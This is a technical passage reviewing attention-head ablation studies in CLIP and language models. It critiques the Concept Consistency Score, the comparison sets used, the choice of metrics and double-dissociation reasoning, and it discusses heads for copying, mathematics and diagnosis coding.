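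Madasu and colleagues started from the five TextSpan descriptions of each late head. They labelled five heads by hand and gave these to ChatGPT as examples, and ChatGPT then named the concept that best fitted each remaining head. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) had already used the same labelling procedure. Next, three other language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet) judged whether each description $T_i$ fitted the head's concept $C_h$. A description counted only if all three agreed. The Concept Consistency Score, or CCS, is the number that counted:

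$$\text{CCS}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}\left[T_i \text{ fits } C_h\right].$$

In the study, a score of 5 is high and a score of 0 or 1 is low. A head labelled "Animals" scored 5, with descriptions that mention a donkey, a penguin and a prairie grouse. A head labelled "Body parts" was in the lowest group because its descriptions include a leg but also a colourful procession and a reading nook.

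One author also judged 100 descriptions from three models. Agreement with the language models, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 to 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the language models sort descriptions much as one informed person would, though this doesn't test whether the descriptions capture what a head does. The choice of five descriptions doesn't seem to matter much. According to Thoughtworks' *Concept consistency score*, a summary from one author's employer, using more or fewer typically changed accuracy by 1 to 3 percent and didn't change the ordering of the results.

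A low score less clearly means that a head is unfocused. TextSpan forces each new description to differ from the previous ones, so a head can score 5 only if its output varies in five distinct ways that all belong to one concept. Heads that track places or colours can do this easily. A head with a narrow function, such as detecting dogs, might get one good description and four unrelated ones, and so score 1.

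The score is also strict. Gandelsman and colleagues present one head as specialised for counting and another for textures. In the study's lists for what appears to be the same model, neither head is among those scoring 5, 3, or 0 to 1. Each must have scored 2 or 4, so they fall in neither the high nor the low group.

### Accuracy with the heads off

The six models come in two sizes. The base models (ViT-B) have 12 layers of 12 heads, including 48 late heads, and the large models (ViT-L) have 24 layers of 16 heads, including 64 late heads. In each model's name, the number after the letter is the width of an image patch in pixels, and the last part is the training data. Madasu and colleagues switched off all the high-scoring heads together and, in a separate test, all the low-scoring ones. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

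| Model | Intact | High-scoring heads off | Low-scoring heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32-OpenAI | 65.08 | 56.07 | 62.39 |
| ViT-B-32-datacomp | 54.95 | 53.14 | 53.72 |
| ViT-B-16-OpenAI | 68.22 | 51.70 | 65.38 |
| ViT-B-16-LAION | 76.92 | 65.55 | 72.51 |
| ViT-L-14-OpenAI | 78.28 | 75.66 | 77.55 |
| ViT-L-14-LAION | 83.37 | 80.07 | 83.25 |

In every model, accuracy fell further without the high-scoring heads, though the drop ranged from 1.8 to 16.5 points. The same was true of all six models on Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, and on two difficult variants of ImageNet. The largest drop in the study was on one of these variants, ImageNet-A, where the accuracy of ViT-B-16-OpenAI fell from 49.85 to 25.49 percent without its high-scoring heads and only to 47.27 percent without its low-scoring ones. Madasu and colleagues also report this pattern for three collections of video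 clips, where CLIP had to find the clip that matched a text.

### Unequal groups

These tables compare pruning many heads with pruning a few. In ViT-B-32-OpenAI, 8 heads scored high and 4 scored low. In ViT-L-14-LAION, the numbers were 21 and 3. The high-scoring group was larger in all six models, so pruning it might do more damage even if every head mattered equally.

A rough correction is to divide each drop in accuracy by the number of heads removed. The study does not report drops per head, so the figures below, in percentage points, are calculated from its published accuracies and head counts.

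| Model | Heads (high, low) | CIFAR-10 (high, low) | CIFAR-100 (high, low) | Food-101 (high, low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32-OpenAI | 8, 4 | 0.55, 0.52 | 1.13, 0.67 | 1.32, 0.47 |
| ViT-B-32-datacomp | 11, 8 | 0.14, 0.21 | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.32, 0.11 |
| ViT-B-16-OpenAI | 10, 4 | 1.42, 0.42 | 1.65, 0.71 | 1.24, 0.34 |
| ViT-B-16-LAION | 13, 6 | 0.30, 1.24 | 0.87, 0.74 | 1.47, 0.87 |
| ViT-L-14-OpenAI | 16, 11 | 0.04, 0.09 | 0.16, 0.07 | 0.15, 0.03 |
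| ViT-L-14-LAION | 21, 3 | 0.09, 0.03 | 0.16, 0.04 | 0.22, 0.22 |

On CIFAR-10, ViT-B-32-OpenAI loses 4.37 points in total from pruning the high-scoring heads and 2.07 from pruning the low-scoring ones, but the loss per head is nearly equal for the two groups. On Food-101, the same model still loses almost three times as much per high-scoring head as per low-scoring head.

Dividing this way assumes that the effects of removing several heads add up, and they may not. Suppose all heads are alike and the damage grows with the square of the number removed, because each loss leaves fewer heads to compensate. Removing 8 heads would then do four times the damage of removing 4, or twice as much per head. Quadratic growth would more than account for the CIFAR-10 result in ViT-B-32-OpenAI, but it would not fully account for the Food-101 result, where the total drop was 5.6 times as large.

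The study tests six models on seven image datasets, giving 42 combinations. Removing either group of heads lowered accuracy in 40 of them. In 35 of those 40, removing the high-scoring group lowered accuracy more in total, and in 30 it did so per head. Removing the low-scoring group lowered accuracy more per head in the other ten, eight of which come from ViT-B-32-datacomp and ViT-B-16-LAION. In the two base models trained on OpenAI's data, removing the high-scoring group had the larger per-head effect on every dataset. The claim still holds after the per-head correction, but much more consistently for some models than for others.

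In the published version of the study, Madasu and colleagues also removed equal numbers of high- and low-scoring heads for CIFAR-100, Food-101 and Country-211 (photographs to be sorted by country). This controls for group size better than division does. Removing the high-scoring heads still caused a substantially larger drop, so group size can't be the whole explanation on those three datasets, though the awkward results are on other datasets.

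### Where the low-scoring heads matter more

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, three of the six models lost more accuracy without their low-scoring heads than without their high-scoring ones. Two of these reversals are tiny, at 7 and 32 pictures out of 10,000, but the third, in ViT-B-16-LAION, is larger. Its accuracy fell from 82.82 percent to 78.91 without its 13 high-scoring heads and to 75.38 without its 6 low-scoring ones, so removing fewer than half as many heads caused nearly twice the drop.

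Removing those six heads also caused a 16.0-point drop on Oxford-pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, almost as large as the 17.3-point drop from removing the 13 high-scoring heads. Madasu and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that pruning low-scoring heads has a minimal effect.

One possible explanation is that the six heads matter mainly through their effect on later layers. None of them is in the last layer, and three are in the earliest layer that the study scored. TextSpan describes only what a head adds directly to the image vector, but zeroing the head in the running model also removes its input to later layers. A head that mainly affects later heads could therefore get a jumble of descriptions and still be important. One could test this by replacing only the six heads' direct contributions, as Gandelsman and colleagues did with whole layers. If accuracy then held up, the damage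 from zeroing the heads must have come through later layers.

Removing heads also improved some results on Oxford-pets. Without their high-scoring heads, ViT-L-14-OpenAI gained 0.25 points and ViT-L-14-LAION gained 2.02. They gained more without their low-scoring heads (0.29 and 3.06 points), of which the second model had only three. Some heads evidently hurt performance on this task. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (Lin et al., 2025) uses such effects deliberately, ablating attention to improve CLIP's image vectors. The gains from removing high-scoring heads show that a given task may not need a head even if its CCS is high.

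### Random heads, and where the high scorers are

For their other comparison, Madasu and colleagues removed as many heads as there were high-scoring ones, chosen at random from the rest, and averaged the results over five seeds. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Food-101, they found that removing random heads caused only minor losses and removing the high-scoring heads caused clearly larger ones.

This fixes the problem of group size and avoids relying on low scorers, which might be unusually useless. The random sets could include many fairly consistent heads. In ViT-B-16-OpenAI, 14 of the 38 late heads outside the top group scored 4. If consistency matters, including such heads should have narrowed the gap, which makes the remaining gap more impressive.

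With five random draws, the p-value for a single model can't fall below 1/6, but six models together could bring it much lower. If pruning the high-scoring heads had done more damage than pruning any of the five random sets in every model, the probability of that happening by chance would be $(1/6)^6$, or about 1 in 47,000. However, the study plots averages, and the average damage from the random sets can be small even when one of them did more damage than the high-scoring heads.

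More importantly, Madasu and colleagues don't describe matching the random heads to the high-scoring heads by layer. In ViT-B-16-OpenAI, six of the ten high-scoring heads are in the last layer. Ten random heads from the rest of the last four layers would include only 1.6 from the last layer on average. If the random heads were drawn from the whole model, 72 percent of the eligible heads would be in the first eight layers, which contribute little directly to the image vector. Pruning the high-scoring heads may therefore do more damage partly because of where they are.

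Ordinary layer matching would be difficult here because high-scoring heads make up so much of some layers. The last layer of ViT-B-16-OpenAI has 12 heads, six of them high-scoring, so every matched set would have to contain the same other six. In ViT-L-14-LAION, nine of the 16 heads in the second-to-last layer scored high, which leaves only seven to match them. A fair test has to include some high-scoring heads in the comparison sets or remove fewer of them at a time.

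### Removing the location heads

In the study's most persuasive experiment, Madasu and colleagues removed only the high-scoring location heads from ViT-B-16 and tested the model on Country-211. Accuracy fell from 22.81 to 14.09 percent. Removing high-scoring heads for unrelated concepts, such as animals, had little effect.

The intact accuracy shows that the model is ViT-B-16-OpenAI. Only one of its high-scoring heads is labelled "Locations", but two more are labelled "Settings", so the experiment may have removed as many as three. Removing all ten high-scoring heads lowered accuracy to 10.72 percent. The 8.7-point drop from removing one to three heads was therefore nearly three quarters of the drop from removing all ten.

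Some of the earlier objections also don't apply to this result. The model has one high-scoring head for animals, in the last layer like the one for locations. If these were the two heads compared, the groups matched in size, layer and CCS, and differed in concept. A high score or a late position would then not be enough to explain the loss. But the comparison involves very few heads, and removing the location head could still hurt performance on most tasks.

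The corresponding test for objects gave much smaller effects. On CIFAR-10, removing the object heads from a ViT-B-32 model lowered accuracy from 87.6 to 86.02 percent, compared with 87.02 for location heads and 87.22 for colour heads. The groups again differ in size, and their sizes depend on which ViT-B-32 model was tested. If it was the OpenAI model, it lost three object heads, two location heads and one colour head, and accuracy fell by 0.53, 0.29 and 0.38 points per head. If it was the datacomp model, it lost five object heads, one location head and three colour heads, and the drop per head was largest for location. The intact accuracy doesn't identify the model, because the main table gives 75.68 and 72.07 percent for these two models on CIFAR-10. A different prompt template might explain the mismatch.

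In ViT-L-14, removing object heads lowered accuracy from 92.1 to 91.25 percent, while removing location or colour heads had a negligible effect. This drop is smaller than the one in ViT-B-32, but it is better evidence for a link to the concept because removing the object heads did more harm than removing the more numerous location heads. This holds whichever version was tested, since the OpenAI version has two high-scoring object heads and nine location heads, and the LAION version has one and four.

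### Bias scores without a comparison set

The "paradox" in the study's title is that high-scoring heads help performance but also, according to Madasu and colleagues, drive social bias. They gave CLIP neutral prompts about 104 occupations, such as "A photo of biologist", and looked at which faces it matched most closely to each prompt. Their measure, MaxSkew, is high when one race or gender is strongly over-represented among the best matches.

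On FairFace, a collection of faces, removing the high-scoring heads lowered MaxSkew in 11 of 12 comparisons. The largest decrease was for race in ViT-B-16-OpenAI, from 64.61 to 55.55, but many of the decreases were under one point. The exception was race in ViT-L-14-OpenAI, where MaxSkew rose from 59.28 to 59.75.

But the bias tables have no columns for low-scoring or random heads, so they lack the third step of the test. Removing random heads might also lower MaxSkew, because a model that has become worse at matching pictures to text may rank faces more haphazardly, and a haphazard ranking is less skewed. In the CLIP model that Yasser and colleagues studied, removing random heads from the same layers left gender bias unchanged on average. This makes Madasu and colleagues' claim plausible, but they would need the same comparison in their own models to support it.

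### Why the large models lose less

On most of the datasets, the two large models lost little accuracy without their high-scoring heads, and the gap between removing high-scoring heads and removing random ones was also smaller. Madasu and colleagues suggest that large models have more redundancy or spread their representations over more heads. To decide between these explanations, they later divided the number of concepts shared by multiple high-scoring heads by the number of high-scoring heads. Thoughtworks reports that this ratio was lower in larger models, and takes this as evidence that they spread out their representations rather than duplicate heads.

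That inference is weak. The ratio counts shared concepts rather than the heads that share them, so it can be low even when duplication is common. In ViT-L-14-OpenAI, nine of the 16 high-scoring heads are labeled "Locations" and two are labeled "Objects", which gives a ratio of 2/16, or 0.125. ViT-B-16-OpenAI has a higher ratio, 2/10, although only four of its ten high-scoring heads share a label with another. The experiment also removed all the high-scoring heads at once, so duplicates among them could not have compensated for the loss. Only heads outside that group could have done so, and the ratio does not include them.

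The position of the heads may be part of the reason. In the four base models, 20 of the 42 high-scoring heads are in the last layer, compared with 8 of 37 in the two large models. If pruning heads in the last layer reduces performance more than pruning heads elsewhere, the base models would be affected more even if all the models spread their concepts in the same way.

Even the large models are not resilient on every task. On Country-211, removing the high-scoring heads reduced ViT-L-14-OpenAI's accuracy from 31.91 to 23.21 percent and ViT-L-14-LAION's from 26.41 to 16.38 percent, relative losses of 27 and 38 percent. Because so many of ViT-L-14-OpenAI's high-scoring heads are about places, its results look more like dependence on particular concepts than general resilience.

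### Two comparisons worth adding

The study's equal-sized comparisons support the claim that switching off the high-scoring heads together usually reduces these models' accuracy more than switching off the same number of other heads. "Essential" is a strong word for that, since ViT-B-16-OpenAI still classifies 51.70 percent of CIFAR-100 correctly without them, compared with 1 percent by guessing. The study also does not establish that losing a head reduces accuracy more because its concept is consistent rather than because of its layer.

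The last layer of ViT-B-16-OpenAI would be a good place to separate the two. It has 12 heads, so there are 924 possible sets of six. A researcher could remove each set in turn and see where the set of six high-scoring heads ranks. All the sets have the same size and come from the same layer, so neither factor could easily explain a top rank. This would also give a complete distribution instead of five random draws.

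Checking the location result would take only 12 runs, each removing a single head in that layer and testing the model on both Country-211 and CIFAR-100. The runs would show whether removing the location head hurts performance more than removing any other head in the layer, and whether it does so only when the task is about places.

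## Measuring the loss and telling it from general damage

Madasu and colleagues judged most removals in CLIP by accuracy, the share of pictures the model classified correctly. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it depends only on whether the right answer comes first, so removing a head that matters a good deal may not change it. A finer measure has another problem, because it also picks up damage that has little to do with the task.

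### Different measures of the same removal

Suppose a test has four questions. The table shows the probabilities that a model gives to the right answer and to the most probable wrong answer, with and without one attention head. The numbers are made up.

| Question | Right, intact | Wrong, intact | Right, head off | Wrong, head off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
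| 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Switching off the head halves the model's confidence in every right answer. Accuracy stays at 75 percent, because the right answer still comes first in questions 1 to 3 and the model already had question 4 wrong. In other cases, accuracy can overstate the damage. If there are only two possible answers, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 in the right answer's probability turns a correct answer into an error, though the model has hardly changed.

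The log-probability of the right answer shows the damage in all four questions. Halving a probability lowers its natural logarithm by $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), whatever its starting value. If an answer has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of theirs.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it expresses the same loss on another scale. In the example it doubles, from 1.84 to 3.69. Researchers usually compute it on ordinary text to check for general damage. Pruning a head that matters only for arithmetic would barely change it, since few tokens in ordinary text are the answers to sums.

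The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole output with that of the intact model. If the intact model gives answer $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the altered model gives it $q_i$, the divergence is

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.50 and two wrong answers have 0.45 and 0.05. If switching off a head swaps the probabilities of the two wrong answers, accuracy and log-probability stay the same, but the divergence is 0.88 nats. The head affects the model's output without affecting its success on the task. As *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out, the divergence is never negative, so it can't distinguish a head that helps performance from one that hurts it. The choice of measure may matter less when the reference model is strong. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model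 Size Interpolation* (2026) used each measure to select layers and got fairly similar results, especially on classification tasks, though the divergence was more consistent.

Some studies use the logit difference, the logarithm of the ratio between the right answer's probability and that of a chosen wrong one. In question 1 it falls from 2.89 to 0.41. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that transplant activity between runs, recommends trying several measures and relying most on the logit difference when they disagree. The logit difference doesn't change when both probabilities rise or fall by the same factor, which is usually an advantage. But if the two probabilities fell from 0.60 and 0.20 to 0.03 and 0.01, it would stay the same, and a researcher would miss that the model had nearly stopped giving either answer.

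*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that plain probability can miss components that work against the right answer. One reason is that a probability already close to zero can barely fall further, while its logarithm can still drop a long way.

### Copying words in GPT-2

Huang tested GPT-2 small on a copying task, which it does almost perfectly, and an addition task, which it can't do at all. Each copying prompt lists four common words and then repeats the first three, as in "lamp river coat seven. lamp river coat", and the right continuation is the fourth word. The addition task is to sum two numbers from 1 to 20. Each task had 200 examples.

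Before measuring any head, Huang divided the copying prompts into a discovery half and a held-out half. For each of the model's 144 heads, the effect of zeroing the head is

$$\Delta_h = \overline{\log P}(\text{right word, intact}) - \overline{\log P}(\text{right word, head } h \text{ off}),$$

where the bars stand for averages over prompts. The five heads with the largest effects on the discovery half were heads 0, 7 and 10 in layer 0, head 3 in layer 1, and head 0 in layer 11, the last layer. Huang then measured these five on the held-out half.

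Placing the hook after the output projection, which is the wrong place, would have ruined the study at this stage. Huang also ran the discovery half this way, and across the 144 heads the measured effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from the correct placement. The two sets of top five heads had none in common.

GPT-2 small gets 99.5 percent of the copying prompts right, with an average log-probability of −0.83, or a probability of about 44 percent for the right word. The right word therefore usually ranks first with less than half of the total probability. Its probability could fall considerably before another word overtook it, and accuracy wouldn't reflect the drop. On arithmetic, the model gets no sums right, and its average log-probability of −7.44 corresponds to about 1 in 1,700. Accuracy can't fall below zero, but the log-probability can still drop, which is why Huang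 used log-probability for both tasks.

The table gives the main results and those for DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads. All drops are in nats.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying accuracy | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Arithmetic accuracy | 0% | 0% |
| Correlation between wrong and right hook | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Held-out drop, top five heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Held-out drop, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
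| Held-out drop, layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Copying drop minus arithmetic drop, top five | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Copying drop minus arithmetic drop, random | 0.011 | 0.023 |

A drop of 0.412 nats cuts the probability of the right word by about a third. This drop is an average from removing each of the five heads separately, so their joint effect is unknown. The five heads matter more for this task than most heads do. None of the 1,000 random or 1,000 layer-matched sets reached the same average (p = 0.001), and the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves of the prompts (rank correlation 0.974).

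It is much less clear whether these heads matter for copying in particular. The copying drop exceeds the arithmetic drop by 0.139 nats, which implies that switching off one of these heads lowers the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.273 nats, two thirds of its effect on copying. About 77 of the 1,000 random sets showed a difference at least as large, giving a p-value of 0.078. Huang then ran a single larger test with 500 examples per task, after committing to report the result. The top heads still had a larger effect than both comparison sets, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274.

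Measuring arithmetic by accuracy would have hidden this problem. Accuracy would have been zero with or without the heads, so the heads would have looked specific to copying.

Arithmetic is still a weak control task. GPT-2 small can't add, so removing heads can't damage its addition. When the right sum becomes less probable, the model may only have become less likely to write a number. Results on DistilGPT2 are cleaner, with a p-value of 0.001 for specificity, but that model is equally bad at addition. Huang also notes that the two models belong to one family, that the study used one split of the data and only zero ablation, and that it doesn't show what the heads compute.

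Prompts like these are a standard test for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains that such a head needs information from an attention head in an earlier layer. The three heads here can't be induction heads because they are in layer 0, the first layer. They may prepare information for an induction head, or do something that most tasks need, which would fit the weak evidence of specificity.

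### Specificity and double dissociation

A large drop on one task can't show that the removed heads are specific to that task, however well chosen the comparison set. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers removed more and more of the heads that seemed important for inferring an abstract rule. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero, whereas in the control condition it reached zero only after they had removed almost every head. This is strong evidence that the task depends on these heads, but other tasks may depend on them too.

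The obvious next step is to test another task and subtract one drop from the other, as Huang did, but the two drops may not be comparable. Suppose accuracy falls from 95 to 85 percent on an easy task and from 40 to 30 percent on a hard one. Both drop ten points, but the hard task loses a quarter of its original score and the easy task only about a tenth. Measured by errors, the easy task suffers more, because its errors triple while those on the hard task rise by only a sixth. Tasks also differ in how easily a small mistake lowers the score. One slip can spoil a long written solution, while a model that picks from four options has some margin for error and gets a quarter right by guessing.

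Comparing two sets of heads helps with both difficulties. Researchers who study brain injuries call it a double dissociation when removing set A hurts task 1 more than removing set B does, and removing set B hurts task 2 more than removing set A does. Here are some made-up drops in accuracy.

| Heads off | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 30 | 5 |
| Set B | 6 | 15 |
| Set C | 12 | 2 |

Sets A and C could differ only in how badly they damage the model, with task 1 being the more fragile task. Sets A and B can't. To see why, let $g_S$ be the general damage from removing set $S$, and suppose the loss on task $t$ is $f_t(g_S)$, where $f_t$ never decreases as the damage grows. Then

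$$f_1(g_A) > f_1(g_B) \;\Rightarrow\; g_A > g_B \;\Rightarrow\; f_2(g_A) \ge f_2(g_B).$$

Pruning set A hurts task 2 less than pruning set B does. If both caused only general damage, pruning set A would hurt task 2 at least as much, so pruning the two sets must damage different things. This argument holds regardless of the tasks' difficulty or units, because we compare drops only within the same task.

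General damage can make pruning set A hurt task 1 more than task 2 while pruning set B does the reverse. Suppose pruning A lowers the scores on tasks 1 and 2 by 3 and 2 points, and pruning B lowers them by 10 and 20. General damage could explain all four losses if task 2 scores fall slowly under light damage and then steeply under heavier damage. The location-head test in CLIP shows only half of a double dissociation, since it includes no task on which the animal heads matter more. Even a full double dissociation needs differences larger than the noise, and it does not show that either set does its task alone.

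In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a good example of specific loss, rather than general damage, in Llama-2-7b. They used transplants to rank heads by how well they copy the next token and, separately, by how well they copy a whole word or name that spans several tokens. Then they replaced the outputs of the top heads in each ranking with averages and gave the model lists of ten words to copy or transform. Without the token-copying heads, the model could no longer copy lists of random tokens but could still translate words and give synonyms and antonyms. Without the word-copying heads, it got worse at those three tasks but still copied random tokens.

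The model could still copy ordinary English words after either kind of head was removed, presumably because both kinds can do it. When Feucht and colleagues switched off 32 token-copying heads and asked the model to repeat a sentence word for word, it paraphrased the sentence instead. Two other models behaved similarly, but in Pythia-6.9b the effect of removing the token-copying heads was less clear. The effects of the two removals were also less distinct for single-token words, where the two kinds of copying are harder to tell apart.

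A crossed pattern can also show that researchers have been using one name for two abilities. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which carry a compact summary of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. A common measure of in-context learning is accuracy on new questions after ten worked examples. An older measure is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

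Across 12 models, removing function vector heads hurt accuracy more than removing induction heads. The two groups partly overlap, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test while sparing the top 2 percent of heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm to accuracy as removing random heads. On the older measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function vector heads in all but the smaller models, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning is therefore much better supported under the older definition than under the usual one.

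### Mathematics heads in Llama and Qwen

Bair and colleagues make a broader case for specific heads, with six models and four abilities. Removing every head in turn is expensive, so they switched off random groups and worked out each head's effect by regression. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, they made 100 runs with about 2 percent of the 1,024 heads off each time, and tested each run on 100 problems from GSM8K. If $y_i$ is the accuracy in run $i$, and $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 when head $j$ is off and 0 otherwise, the model is

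$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $x_j$ is the effect of switching off head $j$, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers noise and any interactions between heads. There are far more heads than runs, so the effects can't be recovered without assuming that only a few heads matter. The fitting method, Lasso, therefore penalises the total size of the effects and sets many to zero. Bair and colleagues then removed the five heads with the most negative effects. In one comparison, this lowered GSM8K accuracy by 48.4 points, about the same as the 47.9-point drop they got after testing all 1,024 heads individually.

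The next table shows the smallest and largest drops among the six models, in percentage points. The general score is again the average of the four tests.

| Ability | Drop on the ability | Drop in the general score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.8–60.5 | 0.2–1.3 |
| Programming | 6.9–49.0 | 0.7–3.7 |
| Swearing | 21.8–80.0 | 0.1–1.5 |
| Rhyming | 17.4–32.7 | 0.5–3.6 |

Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8, and lowered scores on the other tests by less than 3 points. GSM8K seems more fragile than the other tests, but that can't account for a drop of around 40 points.

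Some of this specificity comes from the procedure. Bair and colleagues left out heads that turned up for several abilities, which keeps the general drop small. They also ran the final tests on the full datasets, including the examples used to choose the heads. This matters most for swearing, where six of the 12 prompts had been used for selection. The mathematics result is more reliable, because pruning the heads chosen on GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B also sharply reduced accuracy on the separate arithmetic test. But in Llama-3.2-1B, pruning the GSM8K heads lowered arithmetic accuracy by only 2.0 points, so "mathematics heads" may be too broad a name for them.

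The study doesn't report how pruning the mathematics heads affects programming or how pruning the programming heads affects mathematics, which would be the natural double dissociation, but its appendix contains another. In Llama-3.2-3B, Bair and colleagues found a first-layer head that matters for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Combining their results gives the following accuracies.

| Heads off in Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | MMLU |
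|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Five mathematics heads | 24.8% | 59.2% |
| Head 14 in layer 0 | 64.4% | 23.7% |

Each removal lowers the score on one test and barely changes the other, so differences in overall damage can't explain the table. Removing head 14 reduces accuracy on MMLU to about the level of guessing, but this doesn't show that the head stores knowledge. Bair and colleagues suspect that it handles the format of the questions. If so, the format must be fairly narrow, because removing the head makes no difference to ARC Challenge, another multiple-choice test.

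### Heads that matter everywhere

The heads that Bair and colleagues left out show what general damage looks like. Switching off head 29 in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the average of the two mathematics tests by 81.3 points, but it also lowered programming by 63.4 points and the general score by 37.9. A researcher who tested only mathematics would mistake this head for the most important mathematics head in the model. Reading a few outputs would have revealed the general damage, because the model often repeated one sentence of its working on GSM8K and gave the same function for every problem on one programming test.

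Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, found a way to discount such heads during the search. The study asks which heads in Qwen3-14B decide the diagnosis codes for hospital discharge summaries, with 5,651 codes to choose from. The model writes each code one character at a time, so each decision is the choice of a single token. Saha Roy measures how strongly the model prefers that token to all the others, and calls the difference the margin. A head's importance is how much the margin falls when its average over the document replaces its output. (The model is often wrong about the codes, so this measures which heads produce its choices and not which ones make them correct.)

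To calibrate the method, Saha Roy applied it to places in the text where the model was not deciding anything, with a random letter as the supposed choice. Even after a correction for multiple testing, 309 of the 1,600 heads had a significant positive effect and 282 had a significant negative one. More than a third of the heads thus "mattered" for decisions that did not exist. Saha Roy therefore subtracts a head's effect at these empty positions from its effect at real decisions,

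$$I_h^{\text{specific}} = I_h^{\text{decision}} - I_h^{\text{empty}},$$

and ranks the heads by the result. When Saha Roy tested one half of the empty positions against the other, this method found no heads at all.

The table shows the share of the margin lost for the first letter of a code. A share above 1 means the model's choice changes, and a negative share means the margin grows.

| Heads off | Highest-ranked | Random | Lowest-ranked |
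|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.09 | 1.57 |

With eight heads off, the top-ranked heads clearly stand out. With 100 off, the bottom-ranked heads do almost as much damage as the top-ranked ones, because some of the lowest-ranked heads have large general effects. Turning off 100 random heads does hardly any damage. So doing far more damage than random heads, as both the top-ranked and bottom-ranked sets do here, is poor evidence that a large set of heads is specific to a decision.

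Saha Roy also found that, within a single kind of decision, which of two groups of heads mattered more depended on when they were switched off. One group of 16 heads acts in the reasoning shortly before a code, and another acts when the model writes the code's first letter. Switching off the earlier group during the reasoning removed 1.32 of the margin, against 0.16 for the later group. Saha Roy also interrupted the model and made it name a code straight away. Switching off the earlier group during the interruption removed 0.48, against 1.01 for the later group. Both comparisons use the same measure, so a difference in scale can't explain the reversal.

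*Thinking Sparks!* tests two sizes of a model that learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, and its comparison sets raise doubts about the reasoning heads. The study removes the reasoning heads, the original model's heads, and "TriviaQA heads", which are active on general-knowledge questions. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the figures are percentages.

| Model | Heads off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
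|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 |
| 1.5B | Reasoning | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 |
| 1.5B | Original | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 |
| 1.5B | TriviaQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 |
| 7B | Reasoning | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 |
| 7B | Original | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 |

In the smaller model, removing the reasoning heads hurts AIME more and removing the original heads hurts GPQA more. This is weak evidence of a double dissociation, because each AIME has only 30 problems and the difference between the two removals is one problem in 2024 and two in 2025. Removing the TriviaQA heads, which should have been the unrelated set, wiped out every score, so they evidently include something the small model needs for any task.

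In another of the study's tests, removing heads that became active during fine-tuning on worked solutions caused a similar collapse, cutting the MATH score from 56.0 to 0.1 percent. The 56.0 percent is the model's score before fine-tuning, when those heads supposedly played no special part in mathematics. The study reports no results on non-mathematical tasks for this removal, and general damage seems a more likely explanation than a loss specific to mathematics.

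### When the score goes up

Removing any of the three groups from the 7B model raised its AIME 2024 score by three or four problems. Such gains are common. Some heads may interfere with a task, as Nam and colleagues' gates suggested, but a higher score can also result from how performance is measured or from chance.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that removing most heads other than induction heads appeared to increase in-context learning. It used the older measure, the gap between a model's loss early in a text and its loss later on. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.3 at the 50th token and by 0.1 at the 500th, the model has become worse at both points. But the gap has grown by 0.2, which counts as better in-context learning under this measure.

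In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) zeroed single heads in four language models and tested each altered model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Removing one head from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B raised accuracy on counting and probability by 16 percent. They report that removal consistently brings gains, and define the gain as the score after removing the best head to remove, minus the intact model's score. The main worry is chance, because this definition counts only the head whose removal gave the highest score.

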